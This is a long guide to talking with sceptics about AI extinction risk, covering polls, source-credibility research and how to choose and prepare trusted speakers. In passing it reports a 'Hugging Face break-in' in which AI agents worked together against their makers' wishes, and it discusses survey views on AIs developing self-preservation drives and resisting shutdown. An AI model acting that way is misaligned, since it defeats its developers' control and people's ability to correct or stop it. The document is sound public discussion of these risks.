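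Even the most cynical listener cannot conclude from an executive's profit motive that AI is safe. Suppose the listener starts with a 10% belief that the danger is real, and the executive is 70% likely to issue the warning whether or not it is. The warning is then not evidence either way, so the listener's belief stays at 10% rather than falling to zero. Yudkowsky and Soares say on their website that whether talk of danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger exists, though they concede that it can tell us a little about how far to trust the executives.

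People who play down the risk also have ties to the industry. Clegg spoke for a company that was building AI, one of the people who called the risk an illusion works for Google, and Sacks has been a technology investor for years. A listener who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should discount their reassurances too, and will then have to look at the arguments about the technology itself.

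## Finding out what a particular sceptic doubts

Most Americans already worry about AI. In September 2026, 38% of adults were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were unconcerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll published the next month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that question wording affected the numbers, but more people were negative about AI than positive in all five.

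People who worry that AI could cause human extinction often don't treat it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked other issues higher.

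None of these figures measures how many people think the warnings are marketing. Big Technology complained in September that this was one of only two opinions being heard in public, the other being that AI has a good chance of killing everyone. The marketing view is easy to find among commentators. The science writer Philip Ball, for example, regards extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed (*We're all going to die, but not from AI*).

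Many people in the wider public both distrust the AI companies and fear their products. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have been in both groups. Someone who calls a chief executive's warning a sales pitch may still be afraid of what the company is building.

### Who is less worried

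Concern about AI differs somewhat by politics and age. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The AP-NORC poll found a similar gap between the parties over the speed of AI development, and more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

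CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), however, found that views did not closely follow age or party. People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it. The polls used different questions, which may explain the disagreement. Party does not reliably predict one person's opinion, since about half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too fast, and roughly four in ten liberals did not say they were concerned about it ending humanity.

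Working in the technology industry doesn't seem to make people much more or less afraid. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, and 51% were not. Among all adults, 41% were concerned and 45% were not. The main difference is that fewer technology workers were undecided.

### Five doubts and how to tell them apart

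Someone who says "it's all hype" may hold any of several beliefs. They may think that AI will never be capable enough to threaten humanity, that it is a tool without aims of its own, or that the danger is too far off to matter. Or they may think that other harms deserve the attention, or that the people raising the alarm stand to gain from it. A speaker who guesses wrong can spend the whole conversation answering an objection the listener doesn't have.

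The best opening is an open question, such as "What do you think is going on when people say this?", because the listener may have a doubt the speaker hasn't thought of. The speaker can then ask the listener to suppose that one part of the argument for AI risk is true, and ask what they would think in that case. If the listener would start to worry, that part was what they doubted. If their view wouldn't change, they doubt something else. The questions and answers below are invented examples.

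| The doubt | A question that reveals it | An answer that would confirm it | An answer that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do that | "What would an AI have to do before you thought it could be dangerous?" | "Have a scientific idea of its own." | "It could be a genius and it would still only do what it's told." |
| It is a tool without aims | "Suppose it were better than any scientist. Could it do something nobody wanted?" | "No, a person would have to tell it to." | "Perhaps, but it'll never be that good." |
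| It is far off | "If you knew it was five years away, would you want anything done now?" | "Of course, but it's more like a hundred." | "No, we'd just switch it off." |
| Other harms matter more | "If there were money for both, would you spend some of it on this?" | "Yes, but there never is." | "No, that would be paying for science fiction." |
| The speakers are self-interested | "Would you take it more seriously from someone with nothing to gain?" | "Yes, if you can find one." | "No, they'd be wrong too." |

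How to reply to someone who doubts AI's abilities depends on which ability they name. A listener who says AI will never solve a problem that has defeated mathematicians for decades may have missed the news. But the claim that AI will never run a company for a year without help is a prediction, and the speaker will have to answer it with reasons for expecting otherwise.

People who see AI as a tool may still worry about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. A listener in the larger group may accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and reject only the claim that it could do so against its makers' wishes. If so, the speaker can start with misuse, where they already agree, and say openly that loss of control is a separate claim.

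"It's far off" combines a forecast with an assumption about how long preparation takes. Someone could think AGI is 30 years away and still want safety work to begin now, if they thought the work would take 30 years. The question about five years separates the two. If the listener wouldn't want anything done even with AGI five years away, the date isn't their main objection.

A listener who cares more about other harms may accept every step of the argument for extinction risk and still worry more about paying rent. In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Evidence that extinction is possible won't persuade this listener to give it higher priority, at least until they know what the speaker wants them to give up to reduce the risk.

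If the listener suspects the speakers' motives, a useful question is what the listener thinks the speakers stand to gain. Someone who thinks the warnings are meant to advertise a product will want different evidence from someone who thinks they are meant to win favourable rules.

### Why members of the public rejected the 2023 statement

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities studied why people disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. It showed the statement to 1,101 Americans recruited online and asked them to explain their reaction. Two researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into categories, and an explanation could fall into more than one.

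The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems were more important. Another 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. Only 8.8% said people would keep AI under control, and 5% said AI was not capable of doing harm. Science fiction was mentioned by 2.9%, although safety advocates often worry about sounding like it.

The wording of the statement probably increased the number of people who talked about priorities. It ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so someone could reject the comparison and still want governments to reduce the risk. Younger people were more likely to give this reason (43.3% of those below the median age and 27.8% of those above it). Many of the explanations mentioned climate change. The researchers had not planned the age comparison, so it needs repeating with a larger sample.

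Many of the people who said "not yet" gave no argument beyond the fact that today's AI could not kill everyone. They may also have been relying on beliefs they didn't write down, such as that there would be plenty of warning. A speaker can ask about those beliefs directly.

None of the main reasons Rethink Priorities reported was about the motives of the people who signed the statement. Perhaps few people suspected their motives in 2023, but someone judging a single sentence has less reason to think about motives than someone watching a chief executive on television. The study also came three years before the public arguments of autumn 2026, so it doesn't show how common the suspicion is now.

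The researchers warned more generally that people may not know why they believe what they believe. Someone might reject the statement because nobody they respect takes it seriously, and think of nuclear war only when asked for a reason. The questions in the table have the same weakness, because people can also be wrong about what would change their minds. If a speaker answers the stated doubt well and the listener immediately raises another, the stated doubt was probably not the important one.

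### What AI researchers doubt

Vael Gates had already interviewed about 100 AI researchers in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. According to Field, the interviews suggested that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to anything more philosophical.

Field later used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews, and turned the most common into nine statements for the survey. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that also supported the survey.

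The answers tended to fall into two clusters, which Field calls AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. In the first, people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals or drives also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI. They generally wanted AGI sooner. In the second, people expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These are tendencies across the sample, and an individual can easily hold a mixture of the two views.

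The table shows average agreement with six of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The safety researchers' averages are rough because they come from at most about ten people.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
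| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups hardly differ on whether AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. They differ far more on whether people could turn the AIs off anyway, and on how soon any of this might happen. A safety researcher who tries to persuade a colleague that an AI might resist shutdown may therefore be arguing for something the colleague already believes. Asking why the colleague expects the resistance to fail would be more useful. The answers about timing are the most likely to be out of date, because AI has improved so much since the survey.

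Field also asked how well participants knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would share subgoals such as staying switched on. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract and discussion section that only 21% of experts had heard of the term. That is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and another 16% or so knew a little about it.

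People who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one. Squaring the correlation shows that familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

Even that small correlation may not mean that ignorance causes doubt. Someone who looked at the subject early and found it unconvincing would have had little reason to learn its vocabulary. The handful of safety researchers could also have produced much of the correlation, because they knew the terms well and worried more. Including them would create a negative correlation in the whole sample even if familiarity made no difference among academics and engineers.

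People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. In all, 51% of participants agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only about 37% knew even a little about the term "instrumental convergence", so at least one in seven agreed without knowing it.

If ignorance caused the doubt, giving people the arguments should reduce it. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. One, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI's goals might conflict with ours. Another was from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning about several technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants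 rated the nine statements before and after reading.

Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant, and the effects of the alarming readings were not clearly different from those of the WIRED article. Readers liked Russell's piece best. Field thinks the result may show how firmly people hold their views of AI. But only 87 participants got past this part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also read for less than five minutes, which is too little time to learn a whole field. The result therefore neither supports nor rules out the idea that ignorance causes doubt.

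Some of the written comments show individual doubts that the averages cannot. One participant complained that a reading contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another thought the real misconception was to expect rogue AI instead of slow harm to society through false news, inequality and autonomous weapons. A good experiment might change the first participant's mind, but the second is already worried and would probably find it irrelevant.

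### What the sceptic may know better

A speaker who asks these questions will sometimes find that the listener knows more about part of the subject. Two of Field's participants used their knowledge of earlier forecasts to judge a reading about rapid progress. One compared it with the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. By this participant's account, Kurzweil had extended Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, until chips matched the brain's neurons, and had concluded that human-level intelligence would follow. The other pointed out that the same reasoning would eventually lead to impossibly small transistors.

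Someone outside the field who lost their savings when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000 may have learned the same lesson, having heard confident predictions from people with shares to sell. The internet did transform the economy, but many of the companies that had promised this were gone by then. A speaker could ask this listener what the present boom has in common with that one. If the listener talks about share prices, the two can agree that AI companies may be overvalued and still discuss what the systems can do.

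Workers often know more than researchers about what happens when a machine arrives. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that he could picture "a train of self-driving trucks" running day and night on the interstate. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, roughly one in five people who answered an open-ended question mentioned lost jobs or wealth concentrating among the technology's owners. One respondent expected automation to raise profits but thought the owners would be unlikely to share them.

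This knowledge matters for existential risk as well as for wages. If people gradually hand over control to AI, they will do so partly through ordinary decisions about which jobs to automate and who checks the results. A union representative who has negotiated over such decisions knows how much notice workers get and whether anyone listens when they say a new system doesn't work, which most safety researchers have never had to learn.

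Many sceptics also know a lot about corporate power. In a December 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 81% of Democrats and independents and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. Demand Progress campaigns against those companies, and the wording of the statement invited agreement, but the view is clearly not confined to one party.

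People who know how companies behave can supply a step that a technical explanation leaves out. An engineer who asks why nobody would switch off a dangerous AI may be thinking of a button. Someone who has studied tobacco or oil companies will ask who controls the button and how much money they would lose by pressing it. That person may never have heard of instrumental convergence, but they already understand one reason why a shutdown might come too late. The same knowledge gives them good reason to doubt a company's account of its own product, and the speaker should expect them to do so even when it weakens the argument.

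### Is it "AI denial"?

Some people who worry about AI say sceptics are in denial. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, titled a 2021 paper *AI Risk Denialism*. Field used the paper's classification of objections but preferred the word "skepticism". Field also compared doubt about AI risk with the doubt about climate science that delayed action on climate change, but warned that undue alarm could do harm too.

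Denial usually means refusing to accept what the evidence has established. Scientists have measured global warming for decades and know its main cause. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction by AI in the same way, and Big Technology argues that putting a percentage on it only makes guesswork look like mathematics. Experts also disagree about how serious the risk is, and calling all the doubters among them deniers assumes the conclusion they dispute.

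The word "sceptic" doesn't fit most of the five doubts well. Someone who would rather spend money on today's harms may fully accept that the risk is real. Someone who distrusts Sam Altman doubts a source, sometimes with good reason. Someone who expects AGI in a hundred years is making a forecast, just like someone who expects it in five.

Doubts about what AI can do are the most likely to conflict with established facts. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can work together to do something their makers didn't want, so anyone who says they can't is mistaken. "Denial" may be a fair word for a sceptic who knows what happened and dismisses it. But many people have never heard of the incident, so the speaker should first ask whether the sceptic has.

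Calling someone a denier also has the same fault as calling a researcher a shill, since both explain a disagreement by finding something wrong with the other person. Asking whether any evidence would change their mind is fairer. The friend at dinner might say, "If one of these things refused to shut down and the company couldn't stop it, I'd worry." Evidence could settle that doubt, and the researcher now knows what to look for. If the friend says that nothing could change their mind, the accusation of denial has some merit, but it would have just as much against a researcher who could not name anything that would make them worry less.

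## Choosing and preparing a speaker the audience trusts

The researcher at dinner has an advantage over Dario Amodei because the listener has known the researcher for years. Psychologists study this kind of advantage as source credibility, the degree to which an audience believes a speaker. They usually divide it into perceived expertise (whether the speaker seems to know the subject) and perceived trustworthiness (whether the speaker seems likely to tell the truth about it). People who hear AI warnings as marketing mostly doubt the speaker's trustworthiness, so a better-qualified speaker from the same company is unlikely to win them over.

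A trusted messenger is a speaker whose word a particular audience already trusted before the topic came up. A priest or nurse can be a trusted messenger for some people in a town but not for the rest, who don't know them.

### The same article by Oppenheimer and by Pravda

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested whether the name on an article changes its effect. Students in a Yale history course read four short articles on subjects then in the news, such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Others saw the same article attributed to Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a questionnaire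 five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for Pravda.

The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Hovland and Weiss took the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted the percentage in which a student moved away from it.

| Source | Net change straight after reading | Net change four weeks later |
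|---|---|---|
| Credible | 23.0 | 12.3 |
| Not credible | 6.6 | 14.0 |

The students learned the facts about equally well from credible and non-credible sources, averaging 3.4 and 3.3 correct answers out of four. Distrust affected only whether they accepted the conclusion. Hovland and Weiss summed up this reaction as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

They suggested that after four weeks the students still remembered much of the content but no longer connected it with its source, so their resistance had faded. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect. Critics later pointed out that the rise for the distrusted sources was too small to rule out chance. There is firmer evidence that the credible sources lost their advantage. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the available studies and found that distrusted messages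 became more persuasive over time when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had made a strong first impression. The gain was larger if people learned the reason for distrust after the message.

A company head who warns about AI probably can't count on this sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss expected none where people think of the speaker whenever they think of the issue, and many people may think of AI executives whenever they think of AI catastrophe. The students were also a captive audience, whereas a sceptic at home can stop watching. The more credible source didn't always win, either. Oppenheimer beat Pravda by 36 points to zero, but a gossip columnist slightly outdid Fortune magazine on the future of cinemas.

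A textbook from Guilford Press (2016) describes two studies from the 1970s in which live and video messages drew more attention to the speaker than written ones did, which helped trusted speakers and hurt distrusted ones. A respected neighbour should therefore speak in person, while an expert from a disliked company may do better in writing.

### Why people believe some speakers

Audiences seem to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interest. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes a 1966 study by Elaine Walster and colleagues in which a criminal persuaded people by arguing for stronger law enforcement. He had a poor reputation but no selfish reason to want tougher policing.

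Someone who has never owned shares may not realise what an engineer loses by leaving an AI company early, so whoever introduces the engineer should explain it. Smaller sacrifices can also help, such as the little pride and the useful argument a safety researcher gives up by saying, "I used to make an argument that I now think was wrong."

People also believe those who seem to share their values. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed a theory of this called cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to fit their beliefs about risk to those of their groups. One person's opinion about a vaccine or the climate hardly affects national policy, but that person can lose friends over it.

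In a 2010 experiment, Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,500 Americans arguments for and against requiring schoolgirls to have the HPV vaccine, which protects against a sexually transmitted virus. The arguments came from invented experts whose photographs and book titles suggested their values. When the experts took the sides people would expect from their values, participants with opposing values moved further apart. When an expert who seemed to share a participant's values argued for the unexpected side, the disagreement shrank.

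Scientists can't avoid this problem by sticking to the facts. According to research cited in *The (im-)moral scientist?*, people selectively trust findings that fit their moral values. Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists* that in autumn 2025, 68% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans agreed at least somewhat that scientists act in the public's best interests.

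So far, AI is less politically divisive than climate science. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how liberals and conservatives rated different fields on a five-point scale covering matters such as credibility and bias. The gap was 1.32 points for climate science in 2023 and 0.85 for science in general in 2025, but only 0.28 for AI science in 2025. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. A campaign that relied on speakers from one party could lose this advantage by leading the other party's supporters to see concern about AI as their opponents' cause.

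The third source of influence is local standing. In a study of the 1940 US presidential election, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues noticed that many voters had learned about the campaign by talking to other people. They proposed that ideas often travel in two steps, from newspapers and radio to attentive people, called opinion leaders, and then to the people around them. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955), using interviews in which about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, said whose advice they took on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs.

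There were opinion leaders at every social level, and a woman whom others consulted about films was not necessarily the one they asked about politics. Most of the evidence came from people's memories of who had influenced them, which can be wrong. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that the person a group listens to is its most senior or best-known member. An organiser can ask several members whom they went to the last time something similar came up, and see whose name recurs.

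### Whom people trust about AI

Polls on trust and AI measure very different things. People can trust a company to use AI responsibly without believing its forecasts, or trust a doctor about medicine without caring what the doctor thinks of AI. The table below gives each poll's question along with the results.

A CNBC and Generation Lab poll of 1,088 people in August 2026 had the youngest respondents, aged 18 to 34 according to TechSpot. Gallup asked adults of all ages about businesses in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) covered the widest range of speakers. The network released the results on the day of its gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. The polling company Morning Consult carried out that survey and a separate one that Laughlin describes in *The AI Trust Report*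 (2026).

| Whom the question was about | What it measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine technology leaders | Trust to act responsibly on AI | From 35% (Satya Nadella, Microsoft) to 19% (Alex Karp, Palantir) | TechSpot |
| Businesses | Trust to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" | Gallup |
| AI company chief executives | Trust to make decisions about AI | 13% "a lot", 34% "not at all" | Washington AI Network |
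| Congress | Trust to make decisions about AI | 36% | Washington AI Network |
| Independent scientists | Trust to make decisions about AI | 54% "a lot" or "some" | Washington AI Network |
| Scientists in general | Whether they act in the public's best interests | 51% agreed at least somewhat | Mackey and colleagues |
| Doctors | Whether people trust them or AI more | 63% doctors, 16% AI | Washington AI Network |
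| Close friends and family | Whether people trust them or AI more | 61% friends and family, 16% AI | Washington AI Network |
| Friends | Trust to use AI responsibly | 5 points more trust than distrust | Laughlin |
| AI companies | Trust to use AI responsibly | 14 points more distrust than trust | Laughlin |

None of these questions was about whom people would believe about extinction. The figure for doctors shows that people would rather rely on a doctor than on a chatbot, but not whether patients want to hear about superintelligence at a check-up. The figure for friends in Laughlin's report is about whether those friends would use AI responsibly themselves.

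Even for the same group, small changes in a poll question's wording affect how much trust people express. Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026) reports that 68% of Americans in May 2026 agreed at least somewhat with the statement "I trust science and scientists". That is 17 points higher than the share who agreed that scientists act in the public's best interests, though a different company asked that question some months earlier.

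Amodei has warned about AI more than most executives, but only 24% of the young adults in the CNBC poll trusted him to act responsibly, fewer than trusted Sam Altman (31%) or Mark Zuckerberg (29%). Lahiri (2026) reports in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* that about 75% distrusted him. Some of this distrust may be due to unfamiliarity. Laughlin found that around three quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, and people who must answer yes or no about a stranger may well say no.

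Laughlin's survey also suggests that people who distrust AI companies may still fear their products. A third of respondents agreed that AI companies dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about risk, and only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about their products' limitations and potential risks.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published, asked whom people trusted most for guidance on AI safety, which is the closest question to the one a campaign needs answered. University AI researchers and international bodies ranked highest, followed by AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody, as did 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, so some people are already worried but have no one they trust on the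 subject.

University researchers ranked first, but few names on the list were popular. In Walter and colleagues' 2025 survey, AI scientists averaged 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general, and only 2.67 for sharing the respondent's values. Some respondents may have been thinking of company employees, so an academic with no ties to AI companies should say so early.

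### Comparing the candidates

The next table compares seven kinds of speaker. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and individual speakers may differ.

| Speaker | Likely knowledge | Stake | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic scientist | Deep in one area, often thin on what happens inside companies | Grants, attention and a reputation to lose | People who respect universities, and other researchers |
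| Former AI company employee | How the company works and what its staff believe | Lost pay, but perhaps also shares, a book or a campaign job | Journalists, lawmakers and technology workers |
| Company head | Unreleased systems and company plans | A fortune that depends on the company | Investors, officials and heavy AI users |
| Clergy | Usually little about AI, but long practice in talking about duty and death | Standing in the congregation | Members of their own faith |
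| Politician | The law and official briefings, seldom the technology | Votes and donations | Supporters of the same party |
| Doctor or teacher | How AI affects their own work | Professional reputation, usually little money | Patients, parents and colleagues |
| Friend | Anything from nothing to a career in the field | The friendship | One or two people, who can interrupt |

Some people still trust the heads of AI companies. In the Washington AI Network survey, people who used AI several times a day trusted an AI company's chief executive more than their member of Congress on regulation, by 44% to 34%. In the whole sample, the member of Congress led by 34% to 26%, and the other 40% were not sure.

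Audiences usually don't know an academic speaker. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* cites surveys suggesting that most Americans cannot name a living scientist. Many listeners also expect a lecture. Mackey and colleagues found that only 31% of respondents thought scientists enjoy interacting with the public, and 41% thought scientists value hearing views that might change their minds about the ethics of their field. An academic who leaves half the time for questions and visibly reconsiders something will surprise many listeners.

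Friends and clergy have the opposite problem. They will get a hearing, but they may not be able to answer the second question. The main difficulty in using trusted messengers is that the people an audience trusts most are often those who know least about AI. According to Transformer, the commentator Anton Leicht considers expert credibility one of AI safety's strongest assets and fears that a badly run popular movement would ruin it. John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns on AI risk, wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to speak in their own communities.

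In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), likable or unlikable speakers gave either two or six arguments. Participants who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, whether or not the speaker was likable. Those who expected to discuss something else were swayed by likability instead. A likable speaker with few arguments may therefore persuade people who are half listening but not those who care about the issue.

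People can also keep believing a poor argument because they trust the speaker. The Illinois News Bureau describes work in which Dolores Albarracín and colleagues studied the reverse of the sleeper effect. When people focused on who was speaking, a weak message from a credible source could become more persuasive over time, as they remembered the speaker and forgot how bad the reasons were. A much-loved teacher who tells parents that AI will certainly kill everyone by 2030 could leave them with a false belief that is hard to correct.

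It often helps to split the job between someone the audience trusts and an expert. The trusted person explains why the subject is worth an hour and asks the questions the audience would ask, and the expert answers them. The trusted person takes a risk by inviting the expert. If the expert exaggerates, the audience will blame the trusted person, whom they will see again next week.

### A speaker for a union branch

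Suppose a union branch at a warehouse wants someone to talk about AI at its monthly meeting. Most members probably expect AI to eliminate jobs. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans thought it would reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, as did 84% of those aged 45 to 59. Lower-paid members are also likely to distrust AI companies. Laughlin found that among adults in households with incomes under $50,000, those who didn't trust AI companies to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who did by 22 percentage points. Among adults in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, those who trusted the companies led by 11 points.

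That rules out a company head, and some of the audience would distrust a politician from the start. Former AI company employees would be a reasonable choice, and could say what their colleagues believed and what they themselves had given up by leaving. But the audience may see a well-paid young engineer who helped build AI and now wants sympathy for having stopped.

The organiser asks a few members whom they went to when management brought in new handheld scanners. Most name the branch's safety representative. She has spent years arguing about emergency stops and knows what happens to a warning when acting on it would delay deliveries, but she knows nothing about how companies train AI.

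The speaker should first hear the case privately from someone who will let her challenge it, and she should also read a good sceptic. If she remains unconvinced, the organiser shouldn't ask her to present it, since members trust her partly because she doesn't read out other people's scripts. She could chair a debate instead, or the organiser could ask someone else to speak.

If she thinks the concern is serious, she could spend the first ten minutes explaining why, and then question a researcher from a nearby university. She would interrupt the researcher at the first word that members don't know. The notice for the meeting should say that it will cover the risk of losing control of AI as well as the risk to jobs, because people who came to discuss redundancies would be right to resent an unannounced talk about extinction. It could also say that members will discuss afterwards what, if anything,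 the branch should do, since on Chaiken's evidence, people who expect a discussion pay more attention to the arguments.

The union has an interest too, since fear of automation may bring in members. The representative can mention this before anyone else does. She also shouldn't treat job loss and loss of human control over AI as one subject. Evidence that AI will replace warehouse staff is weak evidence that it will escape human control, and a member may reasonably accept the first claim and reject the second.

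The plan has weaknesses. It takes several evenings of two people's time to reach perhaps 40 members, and the representative may be better at safety work than at public speaking. Researchers have tested familiar speakers in field trials on health, climate and politics, but a warehouse meeting about extinction is quite different from any of those.

### What a non-expert must be able to explain

A non-expert speaker must be able to state the claim without notes or jargon, but doesn't need to know in detail how a neural network works. A good test is to explain the claim to a doubtful relative and ask them to repeat it back. If the relative says "So robots will start to hate us", the speaker needs more practice.

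The speaker must distinguish misuse from loss of control, because audiences switch between the two without noticing. The speaker also needs short replies to "Why would it want to?" and "Why not switch it off?", and should understand each reply well enough to answer one follow-up question.

Knowing the best objection well enough to put it as its supporters would is just as important. A speaker who has read only one side will probably first meet the other in public. The speaker should also be able to separate what people have already observed, such as the Hugging Face break-in, from forecasts, such as human extinction, and should not sound equally certain about both.

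"I don't know" can mean that the speaker hasn't learned something or that nobody has established it, and the audience deserves to hear which. If someone asks how a company tests its models before release, a teacher can say, "I don't know, but people who study this do, and I'll find out." The teacher then has to send the answer to whoever asked. If someone asks for the chance that AI will kill everyone, an honest speaker will say that experts give very different numbers and nobody has a reliable way to calculate one. That may disappoint the questioner, but picking a number to satisfy them would be worse.

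Doctors need to be particularly careful because their audiences are used to following their advice. A doctor speaking about AI can start by saying, "My expertise is in medicine, not AI, but I've read a lot about AI and I'm worried." Some listeners will rightly give the talk less weight as a result. The doctor can still speak with authority on related matters, such as what it's like when a hospital starts relying on software its staff can't check.

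Admitting ignorance too often can also lose the audience's trust. If a speaker can't answer any of the first five questions, the audience may decide that the speaker is only repeating other people's worries. That speaker should introduce someone else, or wait until they are better prepared.

### Saying who paid

Campaigns about AI risk already face accusations of hidden money. Marc Andreessen dismissed them as propaganda and blamed "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, made a milder complaint in a survey of AI safety experts. He said outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust people's stated motives when acting on those motives tends to have the same results as deliberately seeking power.

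Recruiting a local speaker without disclosing the arrangement can damage the trust that makes the speaker useful. If a campaign group pays a pastor to speak and the congregation finds out from a newspaper, its members will have good reason to feel deceived, and they may stop believing the pastor about other things. The pastor may lose a position built up over 20 years, which is a greater harm than the campaign's loss of a speaker.

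Speakers should therefore tell the audience about any fee or travel expenses, who trained them, who wrote their material, and whether they work for or own shares in an AI company. Two sentences are usually enough: "A group that campaigns on AI risk paid for my train ticket and gave me a day's training. I wrote this talk myself, and they haven't seen it." Speakers with no ties can say so. Sceptical speakers have the same duty, so a consultant who calls the risk science fiction should mention any AI companies among their clients.

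The best time to disclose a reason for distrust is before the argument, so that listeners can weigh it as they listen. In Kumkale and Albarracín's review, people who learned the reason only after the message were more likely to move towards the message's position later. A dishonest speaker could exploit this by saving the awkward fact for the end. Disclosure will probably lose the speaker some support in the room.

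### The training on offer

The Frame Fellowship is an eight-week programme for people who make videos and posts for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Akshyae Singh co-founded The Frame, the organisation behind it, because he thought experts were making a fairly simple danger hard to understand. He says he can explain it to his parents. One fellow, Michaël Trazzi, organised a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. It did not report whether the fellows' videos have changed anyone's mind. View counts alone couldn't establish that, because the viewers may already worry about AI.

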